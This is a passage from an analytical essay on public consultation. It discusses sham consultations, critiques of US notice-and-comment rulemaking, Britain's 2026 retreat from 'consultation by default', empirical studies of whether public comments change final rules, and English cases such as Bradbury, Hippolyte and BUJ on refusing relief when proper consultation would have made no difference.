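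A second round of consultation delays the decision, and meetings favour people who are already organised. If Weinberg is right about American rulemaking, many of the people attending would represent industry. A court that rewarded long conversations might encourage officials to talk mainly to people they already know.

### Concessions planned in advance

Officials can also fake an exchange by proposing more than they want and then giving way. The August 2023 email in *Clifford*, about including a harsher option that ministers could retreat from, suggested something close to this. A court that looked only at whether the proposals had changed might have mistaken such a retreat for a response to consultees.

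Supporters of the fourth view can answer that a judge should compare the concession with what people asked for. Adopting a detailed suggestion that the body could not have foreseen, such as the Stó:lō's 12-hour rule, is better evidence of a real exchange than retreating to a position it could have chosen at the start. The judge can also ask whether the concession deals with the main objection, a test that Haringey's exemption for disabled people would fail.

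The comparison will expose a crude sham, but it may miss one run by officials who know their critics well. They can predict a detailed request, leave it out of the draft and grant it later. If a judge also insisted on large concessions, a body that discussed every objection honestly and still found its original plan best would seem to have run a sham. Other bodies would then have a reason to put something in their drafts just to concede it.

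## The sceptics: the tests produce paperwork, not listening

Sceptics think the tests mainly teach officials to produce documents that will pass them, whereas the other four views all assume that a good enough legal test would make public bodies listen. One group thinks formal consultation is for show, because officials do their real bargaining before it starts. Another thinks fear of being sued makes officials slow and defensive, so consultation costs a great deal and improves little.

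The American lawyer Donald Elliott helped to start both arguments. He taught at Yale and served as general counsel of the EPA, the regulator behind the Good Neighbor Plan. He told a 1990 symposium at Duke University that rulemaking had "ossified", or hardened like bone (Yackee and Yackee, 2012, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*). In 1992 he came up with a more famous metaphor.

### Kabuki

Elliott wrote in *Re-Inventing Rulemaking* (1992) that no administrator in Washington who genuinely wants people's input uses full-scale notice and comment to get it. He compared the procedure to Japanese Kabuki theatre, calling it "a highly stylized process" for displaying something that in real life happens elsewhere. In 2001 the law professors David Barron and Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, took up the comparison and called the procedure a "charade".

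Elliott thought that officials do listen, but outside the formal consultation. An official who wants to limit factory emissions needs to know early what equipment exists and what it costs, and the quickest way to find out is to phone the companies that make and use it. By the time the agency publishes a proposal and invites written comments, it has made the main choices. Some of the people who comment have already given their views by phone, and the rest are being consulted for the first time.

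*Good Cause for Goodness' Sake*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, opens with Elliott's comparison. It calls off-the-record contact between senior officials and industry "Rolodex Rulemaking", after the card index people once kept by the phone. It also makes the newer complaint that campaigners can flood an agency with computer-generated form letters.

If Elliott is right, most legal tests start too late, with the published proposal. The American duty to respond covers comments but not phone calls, and after *Eveleigh* an English body that has no proposal yet can ask people loose questions without following the Gunning principles. A council leader who agrees with a developer over lunch to turn the library site into flats can therefore pass those tests as easily as the leaders who decided privately in January.

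Other scholars think better of the formal stage. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a dispute between those who consider notice and comment "largely window-dressing" and those who believe that comments inform the final rules, even if some groups rarely take part. Studies of how often rules change bear on that dispute, but the procedure can be useful even if comments change little. Yackee and Yackee note that a published proposal alerts Congress and the president while they can still intervene, and that the procedure creates a record judges can check. The proposal also informs people whom the agency did not contact beforehand. They have less influence than the companies it did contact, but without the formal stage they might hear nothing until the rule took effect.

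### Writing for the judge

The second group of sceptics worries more about what officials do because a judge may later read the file than about early phone calls. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, gave the classic account in a 1992 article, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He argued that rulemaking had become "increasingly rigid and burdensome" over the previous fifteen years. He partly blamed Congress and the White House for adding reviews and requiring more analysis, but mainly blamed the courts.

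In the early 1970s, appeals judges developed a demanding form of review that lawyers call "hard look" review. McGarity said that compiling a record and an explanation that would satisfy it took a "Herculean effort". He expected that agencies would, as a result, fail to regulate, take too long, abandon proposals halfway, or make policy in ways that avoid notice and comment.

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that the US road safety agency largely gave up making rules about how manufacturers must build cars and turned to recalls, which deal with a dangerous car only after someone has bought it. The agency had lost six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about a recall.

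Judicial review may also make Elliott's complaint more accurate. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, explains that courts reject a rule if the original proposal did not adequately foreshadow it. An agency that changes its plan substantially because of comments therefore runs a legal risk, so it is safest to settle nearly everything before publishing the proposal. He cites Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters's study of ninety EPA rules, in which the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards. A requirement meant to give the public fair notice can therefore move what English law calls the formative stage to before the public hears of the proposal.

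### Counting the rules

Few researchers had tested McGarity's theory against large numbers of rules. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes one early attempt, a 1992 study in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong examined 150 EPA rules and found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

Yackee and Yackee collected the notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior proposed and issued between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with those from 1976 on, when rulemaking had supposedly hardened. If McGarity was right, the department would have issued fewer rules in the later period, abandoned more proposals, taken longer and relied more on informal substitutes. According to Pierce, the data covered 2,718 rules. The department issued most of them within a year of proposing them and the vast majority within two years,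 and the average time differed little between the two periods. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence of a serious or widespread problem was mixed and relatively weak.

Their other studies had similar results. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all the federal agencies actively writing rules between 1983 and 2006, and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, though the effect might fade or reverse as a proposal aged. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and again found signs that agencies issue numerous rules.

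Pierce, who admits that he accepted the theory long ago, raises three objections to the Interior study:

- **The starting point.** The Yackees measured time from the published proposal, which leaves out the years of drafting before it.
- **The choice of rules.** They included every rule, but he thinks only controversial, high-stakes rules have ossified. The White House classes about a hundred rules a year as economically significant.
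- **The dates.** Courts were already making rulemaking difficult before 1975, and Supreme Court rulings in 1973 and 1978 removed some of the obstacles. The earlier period therefore can't serve as a picture of rulemaking before the trouble began.

The first two objections are strong, but Pierce pushes the first too far. He uses the proportions in the EPA study to estimate that most of the Yackees' rules really took six to eight years. That study looked at limits on toxic air pollution, but Pierce himself says that most rules are uncontroversial and agencies can issue them quickly. The objection about dates is also a little unfair, because the Yackees took their dividing line from McGarity's own account. Pierce would prefer to compare rulemaking before and after 1906, when Congress first combined compulsory procedures with court review. But so much else about government has changed since then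 that it would be hard to know what caused any difference.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Both accept that agencies issue ordinary rules fairly quickly and that a few important ones take many years. The Yackees mention the US workplace safety regulator's long and unsuccessful attempt to set ergonomics standards. Pierce conceded that most studies of the hundred or so major rules issued each year had examined only one rule or a handful.

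Delay is also only part of the complaint. An agency could finish a rule in eighteen months and still spend most of that time writing passages for a judge. That rule would count as a success in the Yackees' figures, so they are better evidence against the charge of delay than against the charge of defensive paperwork.

### Britain turns against "consultation culture"

In 2026 British ministers took up both complaints. On 26 March the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Government Delivery*, announced a programme to remove bureaucracy and shorten the time between a minister's decision and its delivery. In a press release the same day, *Ministers rip up consultation culture*, the government promised to make it harder to write new consultation duties into legislation and to use AI to find existing ones that were disproportionate. A pilot had found 131 consultation requirements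 in ten pieces of legislation. The government cited as excessive one department's consultation on a change to how it produced its annual report. It also said that consultation was necessary and helpful where a policy affects a wide range of complex groups.

Thomas-Symonds was asked in Parliament for the evidence behind the figure of 131 requirements, and replied only that a purpose-built AI tool had found them (*Public Consultation*, 2026). The figure is also a poor measure of the burden, since one duty may apply every month and another once in twenty years.

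In PoliticsHome's *We cannot let the state be slowed by its own procedures*, Richard Hermer, then Attorney General, argued more broadly that slow procedures leave ordinary people feeling that the state is distant and immovable. He also argued that people who believe in effective government should not leave its defence to those who want to dismantle it. On this argument, delay also damages public trust, which consultation is supposed to build.

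The campaign continued under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 31 July the government published the Cabinet Office's *Rewiring the State* (2026), a plan mostly about moving power from Whitehall to local leaders. In a passage that Rhion Jones quotes, the government also promised to replace "consultation by default" with "new and modern forms of public participation" and to consider revoking "performative" statutory duties.

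On 7 September the Chancellor, John Healey, the First Secretary of State, Louise Haigh, and the Attorney General, Ellie Reeves, sent all UK Government ministers a letter on simplification. They complained that consultation had become "an industry of dither and delay" which often failed to hear from the most relevant people. They said ministers should now normally just decide and act, and departments should consult formally only if a statute requires it, if failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair, or if ministers see a good case for it. They also told ministers they could act despite a high legal risk, provided they had a "tenable legal argument".

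Three days later the government published another press release, *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*. By then the AI tool had found about 7,000 consultation duties in the statute book. The government said that duplicate consultations had delayed the addition of folic acid to flour for seven years, despite overwhelmingly positive responses. Between 2019 and 2023 it had also consulted the public three times on compulsory microchips for cats, including on the legal definition of a cat. The press release doesn't say whether any law required ministers to keep consulting, so these delays may have come more from indecision than from fear of the courts.

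The government promised new guidance and a vision for public participation in the autumn. Consultation Guru's practitioner blog post of 24 October, *Do we REALLY want a ‘Minister for Not Listening’?* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming.

### What a letter can change

The letter does not change two of the four routes to a duty to consult, statute and conspicuous unfairness. Kumar-Banerjee, writing for the Constitution Society, infers that it is aimed at the other two, a promise to consult and an established practice of consulting. She doubts it will narrow either much.

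Ministers can stop promising consultations without legislation, and if a department openly gives up a practice, people will find it harder to claim later that they were relying on it. But ministers can't cancel an existing promise by writing to one another. Suppose a department has clearly promised to consult tenants before changing their rent rules, then cites the letter and goes ahead without asking them. The tenants can still sue, and the judge will still ask whether breaking the promise was unfair enough to be an abuse of power. Consultation Guru's *Can Ministers deliver their ‘Simplification and Agency’ agenda?* (2026) expects the government to have trouble here, because judges don't like being told to legitimise unfairness. Mondaq's *Playing The Odds* calls this part of the letter "courageous".

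The wording may allow a less confrontational reading. The UK Government told departments to think about "what is fair in the particular circumstances" when they reconsider an old promise. A department that did this honestly would often conclude that it had to keep the promise.

Statutory duties are harder to remove because the legislation has to be changed. In April Thomas-Symonds said only that "all options are being considered" when asked whether the programme would need an Act of Parliament. The September letter set a goal of repealing unnecessary duties within this Parliament and asked departments to look for suitable bills. Consultation Guru expects this to be slow. Many duties are tied to other parts of an Act, such as what the authority must do with the replies, so a repeal would mean rewriting those too. Governments also accepted some duties as concessions to get a bill through the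 House of Lords. The charities, unions and trade associations that would lose a legal right to be heard are likely to object.

The letter instead favours "more participatory policymaking", in which ministers and officials involve people earlier and more directly. That would partly meet Elliott's criticism, since people would have a say before the main choices were made. But the Gunning principles often wouldn't apply to these early discussions, and Mondaq notes that they may be harder to challenge in court for that reason. The law might treat an excellent early discussion the same as one to which ministers invited only their friends.

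### Where the objections would go

Few of the critics defend the present system. Dzimwasha and Hodgkin, in *Clearing the consultation sludge is welcome*, responded to the March plans for the Institute for Government, a think tank. They agreed that consultations too often become compliance exercises that do nothing to improve the policy. Consultation did not prevent Andrew Lansley's reorganisation of the health service, which they called disastrous, despite the many concerns raised. They worried that the government would replace excessive process with too little scrutiny, and wanted it to judge the reforms by whether policies become faster and better rather than by how much consultation time it saves.

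Lawyers writing on Mondaq argued that "removing consultations doesn't remove opposition, it risks just moving it". People who can't object at the start may go to court at the end, when changing course costs more. Companies and campaign groups may also turn to private lobbying, which is harder for others to see. The lawyers' main example is the government's employment rights bill, which ministers had committed to introducing within 100 days of taking office. The government drafted parts of it without fully consulting employers and others, then withdrew some proposals while the bill was going through Parliament, including protection from unfair dismissal from a worker's first day in a job.

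The example supports the general point that objections resurface, though these resurfaced in Parliament, not in court. The lawyers also say that legal challenges to tax policy almost always fail, so a group that opposes a tax change has little reason to sue. For infrastructure, the government wants to limit legal challenges while it cuts consultation. If it does both, more opponents may turn to private lobbying, which favours people who already know a minister. This is a prediction, because the reforms are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects.

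Spotlight on Corruption's *The government’s plans for consultations could threaten public trust in politics* (2026) raised the same concern about access in March. The campaign group pointed out that 72% of the public already feel powerless to influence decisions that affect their lives, and wanted the government to make consultations more worthwhile. The Consultation Institute's *What replaces consultation by default?* (2026) urged ministers to create a replacement before removing the safeguard.

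Consultation Guru suggests one such replacement, in which the government would keep a public register of formal consultations. Those on the register would have to meet the Gunning principles, which people could enforce in court, and looser guidance would apply to everything else. This would address much of the complaint about delay while keeping legal protection for important decisions. The hard part would be deciding which consultations go on the register, since a minister who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to call a decision minor.

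The two sceptical arguments therefore support different reforms. If the main problem is delay, holding fewer formal consultations makes sense. If the problem is that officials bargain in private with people they know, as the Kabuki argument holds, cutting formal consultations leaves only the private bargaining. The British government uses both arguments to support the same cuts, but the Kabuki argument supports them only if something open to everyone replaces the lost consultations.

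### Repeal without comment in the United States

American agencies can skip notice and comment under the "good cause" exception. On 9 April 2025 the White House told them to use this exception when repealing regulations they considered unlawful. According to *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake*, which quotes the instruction, agencies must include with each repeal a brief statement of why the exception applies.

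An agency can reasonably skip public comment if no comment could change the result, as when a court has struck down a rule and the agency is only deleting the text. Skipping it is harder to justify when lawyers disagree about whether the rule is unlawful, because commenters would want to argue that point. People who had relied on the rule would also have no chance to explain how its repeal would hurt them. And because the agency receives no comments, its duty to respond to them never arises.

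Opponents can still ask a court to decide whether the agency really had good cause. The note says that agencies have probably avoided the good-cause exception in the past because they feared lawsuits and hostile judges. The Supreme Court has said little about when the exception applies.

The note recommends using the exception more, but for nearly the opposite purpose. It says agencies should escape the burdens that judges added to notice and comment and adopt better ways of hearing from the public, modelled on efforts under President Biden. But the exception doesn't require an agency to hear from the public in some other way, so an agency could skip notice and comment without replacing it.

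## Do comments change decisions?

If Elliott's Kabuki comparison held for every rule, agencies would issue the same rules whatever the public wrote. They could still pass the legal tests by publishing clear proposals, allowing enough time and answering each important comment, so passing would show very little about whether a consultation was genuine. The studies of delay don't show whether comments change rules, but other researchers have compared proposals with final rules to see if the differences match what commenters asked for.

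The largest of these comparisons come from the United States, where most agencies post proposed rules, comments and final rules on a public website, regulations.gov. Comparable British figures are scarce. The American rates may not apply in Britain, where a public body generally doesn't have to answer each point.

### Who got results

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up more of the commenters. If they are right, comments can change decisions, but mainly when they come from people who probably had other ways to reach officials.

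A year earlier, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had studied lay commenters in *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy* (2005). According to *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), he wanted to measure whether agencies seriously consider lay comments, and scored a sample of comments by hand using five questions about their sophistication. Sophistication matters because officials need comments they can use. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. A lay commenter who writes only that a rule is unfair may be right, but gives officials little help in redrafting it.

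By 2015 some scholars regarded the general question as answered. *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) cites four studies for the statement that comments are "consistently found to affect rule development". But that statement doesn't cover how often comments affect a rule, or whether they change anything important.

### Replies that change nothing

An agency can cite or answer a comment without changing the rule in response. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no responsive change to the binding text, as Fan and Yao report. Tran and colleagues add that agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

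His figures support the complaint that officials write for the judge. They also weaken the third view, because they show that a published answer is poor evidence that the comment had any influence. Still, about a third of the citations came with a change, which is a lot if the procedure is a sham. Some of the others may not have called for a change, since an agency has no reason to alter its proposal in response to a comment that supports it.

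Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* had found a similar gap between answering comments and acting on them. Comments asking only for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, but comments on substance did so much less often. Agencies gave much more detailed answers to comments about a rule's legal basis than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy because of them. The length of an answer may therefore reflect the risk of a lawsuit more than the comment's effect on the decision.

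The gap is widest for mass campaigns, in which an organisation persuades thousands of people to send nearly identical letters. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* describes an analysis of about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. The agency responded to most comments, as procedure requires, but the campaigns did not produce substantive changes.

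Comments do occasionally change decisions. In 2022, when Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, was deciding whether to cover a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, it proposed to exclude people with Down syndrome. More than 1,000 comments, over a tenth of the total, came from people who said they were relatives and carers of people with Down syndrome. According to *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare*, the agency removed the exclusion and explicitly noted the change. These comments may have worked because they asked for one specific change and came from people who knew what the exclusion would mean.

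### Following each obligation

A rule can run to hundreds of pages, so saying that it "changed" means little. Leahey argues in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that researchers should track the individual clauses that set out what people must, must not or may do. Fan and Yao did this for EPA rules.

The study started with 786,197 comments sent to the agency between 2010 and 2022. It covered 36 rulemakings, some chosen at random and others because they had attracted exceptional attention, which supplied 70,075 analysable comments. Software picked out the obligations in each proposed and final rule, and a language model checked them and matched comments to the obligations they addressed. Another program then compared each proposed obligation with the final text. Seven rulemakings yielded no usable proposed obligations, which left 12,243 obligations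 from the other 29.

Commenters had addressed only 684 of these obligations. The EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5% of all the rest. The gap didn't depend on any single rulemaking, and it grew slightly when Fan and Yao counted each batch of near-identical letters as one comment.

Heavily discussed obligations may still be revised more often for reasons that have little to do with the comments. When the EPA rewrites a controversial rule from end to end, the obligations in it will attract more comments and undergo more revision than those in a quiet rule, even if the agency pays no attention to which ones people discussed. Fan and Yao therefore also compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87. Since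 a ratio of 1 would mean no link, the data are consistent with a strong link, no link or a slightly negative one. The result is inconclusive, so it doesn't prove that comments do nothing.

Most of the EPA's revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. The published figures imply that the EPA revised roughly 6,300 obligations, but only 684 obligations drew a comment. Even if the EPA had revised all 684, about nine in ten revisions would have been to other obligations. On its face, this is strong evidence that most changes come from something other than public comments.

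The true share is probably lower. Only 32.1% of the comments in the selected rulemakings were in a form that Fan and Yao could analyse. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and many organisations submit theirs this way. Fan and Yao recovered just 1,634 attachments, so the long technical submissions, which are the most likely to discuss a particular obligation, are also the most likely to be missing. A comment can also change an obligation it doesn't mention. For example, if a manufacturer persuades the EPA that a whole programme costs too much, the agency may relax many requirements that the manufacturer didn't list.

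Fan and Yao also asked whether it mattered which side commenters took. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some obligations had both, which makes the comparison less clear. The result still suggests that the agency did not simply count supporters and opponents, which the law does not require it to do.

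### Nearly the same words

Fan and Yao's program classified what had happened to each obligation by scoring how similar the proposed and final texts were. A score of 0.95 or more counted as no change, 0.85 to 0.95 as an editorial refinement, 0.55 to 0.85 as a substantive modification, and anything lower as the agency having dropped the obligation.

They then tested the program on 150 pairs of texts, including all 116 heavily discussed obligations it had labelled as edited or modified. The two researchers judged each pair separately, without seeing the program's label. They counted a change as substantive rather than editorial if someone bound by the rule would have to behave differently. They disagreed about only six pairs.

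The program agreed with the researchers' settled judgement on whether a change was editorial or substantive far less than the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers' agreement with each other had a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, and the program's agreement with their settled judgement had a kappa of 0.137, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The program classed 58 of the 116 obligations as editorial changes and 58 as substantive, while the researchers classed 100 as substantive, 15 as editorial and one as unchanged.

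An agency that changes "report a leak within 30 days" to "report a leak within 3 days" barely alters the wording but makes the duty much stricter. An agency can also rewrite a whole paragraph without changing anyone's duties. Measuring responsiveness by wording can therefore miss important changes and count trivial ones. An agency that knew it would be judged this way could improve its score by rephrasing its rules.

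The problem also affects Fan and Yao's main result, because their figures of 69.0% and 51.5% count every kind of revision, whether it changed a duty or only the wording. According to the human labels, the EPA changed the substance of about 60% of the heavily discussed obligations. But the researchers checked too few of the other 12,000 obligations by hand to show whether that share is unusually high.

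Other choices in the method can change the results just as much. When Fan and Yao's program accepted a match only if the final text was in the same section of the rule, the share of modified obligations rose from 27.4% to 61.8%, because the EPA often renumbers provisions it has kept. By their preferred method, the agency dropped fewer than 2% of its proposed obligations. Counts published in *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of 44 agencies, imply a dropped share of about 43%. The agencies and years differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Much of it probably comes from how each team decided that two passages were the same provision.

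The audit also offers evidence on who gets results, but it is too thin to contradict Yackee and Yackee. Organisations made up most of the commenters on 13 of the 15 obligations with editorial changes, but on only 57 of the 100 with substantive ones, which might suggest that organisations mostly win small corrections. However, the website removes the names of organisations from the data, so Fan and Yao had to guess from the titles of the comments who was writing for one. Under a stricter way of guessing, organisations made up the majority on only 4 of 111 obligations. The pattern was also inconclusive within individual rulemakings.

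Fan and Yao suggest that organisations and individuals take part in different kinds of rulemaking. They think the inequality arises earlier, because only some people have the resources to find the obligation that affects them, work out its consequences and object before the deadline. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

### Borrowed wording

Spangher and colleagues are much more optimistic about public comments. They collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 2016 to 2026, and used language models to link comments to the provisions they discussed and to the agencies' replies. In their replies, agencies agreed with the comment 25% of the time, partly agreed 11% of the time and disagreed 35% of the time. Most of the remaining replies presumably just acknowledged the comment or were unclear. Agencies therefore agreed at least partly in 36% of replies,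 which is close to the one-third of citations that came with a change in Love's study, though the two figures measure different things.

The study also looked for commenters' own words in the final rules. Among comments linked to a provision that the agency modified, the agency copied wording directly from 10.8% and addressed the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For comments linked to a newly added provision, the figures were 26% and 32%. Human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed 80% of the cases that the model had labelled as direct borrowing.

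These percentages cover only comments that the researchers could link to something the agency changed or added, and leave out those about provisions that stayed the same, so they don't mean that a quarter of all comments succeed. The researchers linked only about 18% of comments to any reply, partly because so many came from mass campaigns.

When an agency agreed with a comment in its reply, the comment's wording appeared in the rule 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when the agency disagreed. This is the most useful result for the third view. A reply alone shows little, but a reply that accepts the point is usually followed by a matching change, which a judge can check in a particular case by reading the final rule.

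Spangher and colleagues conclude that comments substantially affect the course of regulation. Wording that a rule shares with a comment is better evidence of influence than a revision to a provision someone discussed. But a trade association may have suggested the same sentence by phone before submitting its comment, in which case the comment only records influence the association had already had. The audit by Fan and Yao is also a reason for caution, because a borrowed phrase may clarify a rule without changing what it requires.

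### What the final text can't show

When officials keep a proposal despite objections, the final rule looks the same whether they studied the objections and found them wrong or ignored them. Richard Thompson Ford, a law professor at Stanford, raised this difficulty in 2026 when the American Bar Association's council for legal education voted to repeal Standard 206, its diversity rule for law schools. Most commenters had asked the council to keep the rule. In *Do Notice and Comment Periods' Data Influence Policy Decisions?* (2026), Ford accepts that their arguments may not have persuaded the council, but he suspects that most members had already decided that repeal was necessary to placate the Trump administration. We can't tell from the number of objections which explanation is right.

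Comments can also prevent changes. If a group of doctors persuades an agency not to weaken a proposed safety limit, the limit in the final rule will match the proposal. The doctors' influence would not show up in a study that counts revisions.

When a rule's text does change, comments may not be the cause. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, reviews many rules before agencies issue them, and interest groups lobby it during the review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 reviewed regulations and found that lobbying was associated with changes during the review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. A company may both lobby and comment, and a researcher who reads only the comment will attribute the change to it. A rule can also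 change because of a court ruling or a legal deadline, or because the agency's own engineers reconsider. In Fan and Yao's sample, commenters had addressed only 3 of the 210 obligations that the EPA dropped, so the agency probably dropped nearly all of them for reasons like these.

The published proposal is also an awkward starting point for measuring influence. If Elliott is right that officials telephone companies before they write it, the companies' biggest successes are already in the proposal and don't appear as changes. Officials may also adjust a draft because they expect a group to object, so the group influences the rule before writing anything. And an agency can include a harsh provision that it plans to drop, much as the August 2023 email in *Clifford* suggested. Comparing the proposal with the final rule would miss the first two kinds of influence and count the planned retreat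 as a success for the commenters.

These studies cover only the decisions that agencies opened to comment. *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures* warns that studying notice and comment while ignoring how agencies avoid it can give a false picture of how agencies, judges and organisations affect policy. If agencies avoid consulting on the rules they least want to change, studies of the remaining rules will overstate how responsive agencies are. This problem could grow, because Balla and Bunea (2026), in *No Further Comment*, report that governments in the United States and Europe have recently narrowed the opportunities for comment. Their examples are the American use of the good-cause exception to repeal rules and the European Commission's faster procedures for drafting legislation.

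For these reasons, a court can't judge whether a particular consultation was genuine by how much the proposal changed. But the studies make the extreme version of the Kabuki argument hard to believe, because commenters' specific requests, and even their sentences, appear in final rules too often.

A consultation that doesn't change the decision may still spare people a sense of injustice, one of the purposes of consultation named in *Moseley*. *Feeling heard*, a research review, reports that people can value having a voice even if they don't believe they influenced the decision. But they need to feel that the decision-makers considered their views.

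## When a proper consultation would have made no difference

A claimant who proves that a public body consulted unfairly, or should have consulted and didn't, can still lose. In England and Wales, the judge must also consider whether a proper consultation would have changed the decision, and if it almost certainly wouldn't have, the decision usually stands. Repeating the consultation may then seem pointless to people who value it for producing better decisions, but those who value having a say lose something even if the result would have been the same.

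Judges have long had discretion to refuse relief (any remedy) to a claimant who has proved an error. Under the older case law, they could refuse it on the ground that the error made no difference only if the public body would inevitably have made the same decision. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, added by Parliament in 2015, now requires the High Court to refuse relief if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been "substantially different" without the unlawful conduct.

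*Making a difference* (Green and Rowlands, 2026) quotes the Court of Appeal's summary of how this changed the law. Refusing relief became a duty, and judges no longer had to find that the outcome would inevitably have been the same, or that it would have been exactly the same. A judge may still grant relief for reasons of "exceptional public interest", but must certify that those reasons exist. If the public body raises the point at the start of a case, the judge must consider it then, so a claim can fail before a full hearing.

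### The sheep farm

The Court of Appeal's *Bradbury and BBNPA* (2025) explains how judges should apply the section. A farmer's son in the Brecon Beacons National Park, in Wales, wanted to roof a yard and a sheep-handling area. The farm lies in the catchment of the River Wye, a protected river that was polluted with phosphates, partly from manure. The park authority therefore had to consider an ecological assessment before granting planning permission.

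A council's planning committee voted to grant permission before an ecologist had finished the assessments, so neither the committee nor the public could read them first. This was unlawful. But the finished assessments concluded that certain planning conditions would protect the river, and the committee had already imposed materially identical ones, so the judges left the permission in place.

Rosalind Bradbury, who brought the case, argued that people might have made new points if they had seen the assessments, such as warning that the roofs would let the farm keep more animals. Lord Justice Lewis replied that this issue didn't arise from the assessments. It had been part of the planning dispute from the beginning, the authority had taken independent advice on it, and anyone could have raised it without the missing documents.

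Lewis also said judges should trace the effect of the error on the process that took place, and warned them not to imagine the process without the error and then predict what the authority would have done. If they can't tell what the authority would have decided, the bar on relief is unlikely to apply.

The distinction is slight, since a judge can hardly say what was "highly likely" without making a prediction. It worked in *Bradbury* because the missing documents existed by the time of the hearing, and the judges could compare them with the decision. When a public body hasn't consulted at all, there are no responses to compare.

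The Court of Appeal faced that difficulty in another 2025 case, *Greenfields*, which Green and Rowlands describe. The Isle of Wight Council had granted permission for 473 houses without first publishing its agreement with the developer, which included a financial contribution, so the public had no chance to say whether the contribution was enough. The judges couldn't tell whether comments would have changed the contribution, so they did not refuse relief.

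### A decision nobody had considered

*Hippolyte* (2025) also lacked evidence about what the public body would have done. Jeanell Hippolyte, whose parent belonged to the Windrush generation of Commonwealth migrants, applied for permanent permission to stay in the UK. The Home Secretary refused because Hippolyte had not lived there continuously, but never considered using the power to waive that requirement. The High Court found this failure unlawful but denied relief because it thought the Home Secretary would very probably have rejected the application anyway.

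Jackson explains in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* that the Home Secretary had filed no evidence of how she would have used the power. The Court of Appeal held that the first judge had speculated about the merits of a decision nobody had taken. The government offered internal emails about applications by Hippolyte's siblings, but these didn't show that a refusal was highly likely. Jackson notes that this was the first time an appeal court had reversed a refusal of relief under the section.

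The reasoning in *Hippolyte*, which was not a consultation case, also applies to a council that never asked people what they thought. The court must decide how the council would have reacted to arguments it never heard. According to Green and Rowlands, the judges in *Greenfields* wanted the public body to give a full, accurate and clear explanation in a witness statement. A body that relies on its barrister's assurances will therefore probably fail. Filing a careful statement gives it a better chance, although its own officials write that statement after the claimant has sued.

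### The Poverest Centre

The London borough of Bromley had two adult education centres. The Poverest Centre, in Orpington, ran most of the courses for adults with learning difficulties and disabilities. The claimant, anonymised as BUJ, is an autistic man in his late thirties with learning disabilities and epilepsy. He had attended the centre four days a week for about fourteen years. He could get there in fifteen minutes, which mattered because longer journeys could bring on seizures and he could use only the bathroom at home.

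Bromley was short of money. A review of its buildings put the cost of repairs and maintenance at up to £164 million and listed Poverest among 20 surplus properties suitable for housing. On 22 January 2025 the council's executive decided to close the Poverest centre. It planned to move the specialist courses to its other centre, Kentwood, 30 to 45 minutes away by road, and to run others in places such as libraries. The council told learners in April. Letters to users mentioned a 30-day consultation, but the council later accepted that this was a mistake, as it had intended to consult only on how to run the new service.

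In *BUJ, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Bromley* (2026), Andrew Burns KC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, held that the council should have consulted the learners and their families or carers before deciding. They had something relevant to say about whether the need for specialist courses in the south of the borough outweighed the case for closure.

Burns nevertheless refused relief. He relied on the council's reports and witness evidence, which he thought explained its reasons fully and clearly. Kentwood suited its deprived and densely populated area and was not appropriate for other uses, while Poverest could hold up to 50 homes. Keeping both centres and building fewer homes at Poverest would not have met the council's financial or housing needs. He concluded that nothing said in a consultation "could or would have changed the outcome".

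BUJ appealed, and on 10 July 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the decision to close the centre. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Lack of consultation sees Court of Appeal quash decision by council* (2026), Lord Justice Dingemans upheld the duty to consult because the 99 learners with learning difficulties and disabilities were a small group whom the council could easily identify, and because for some of them Poverest was the centre of their lives outside the home.

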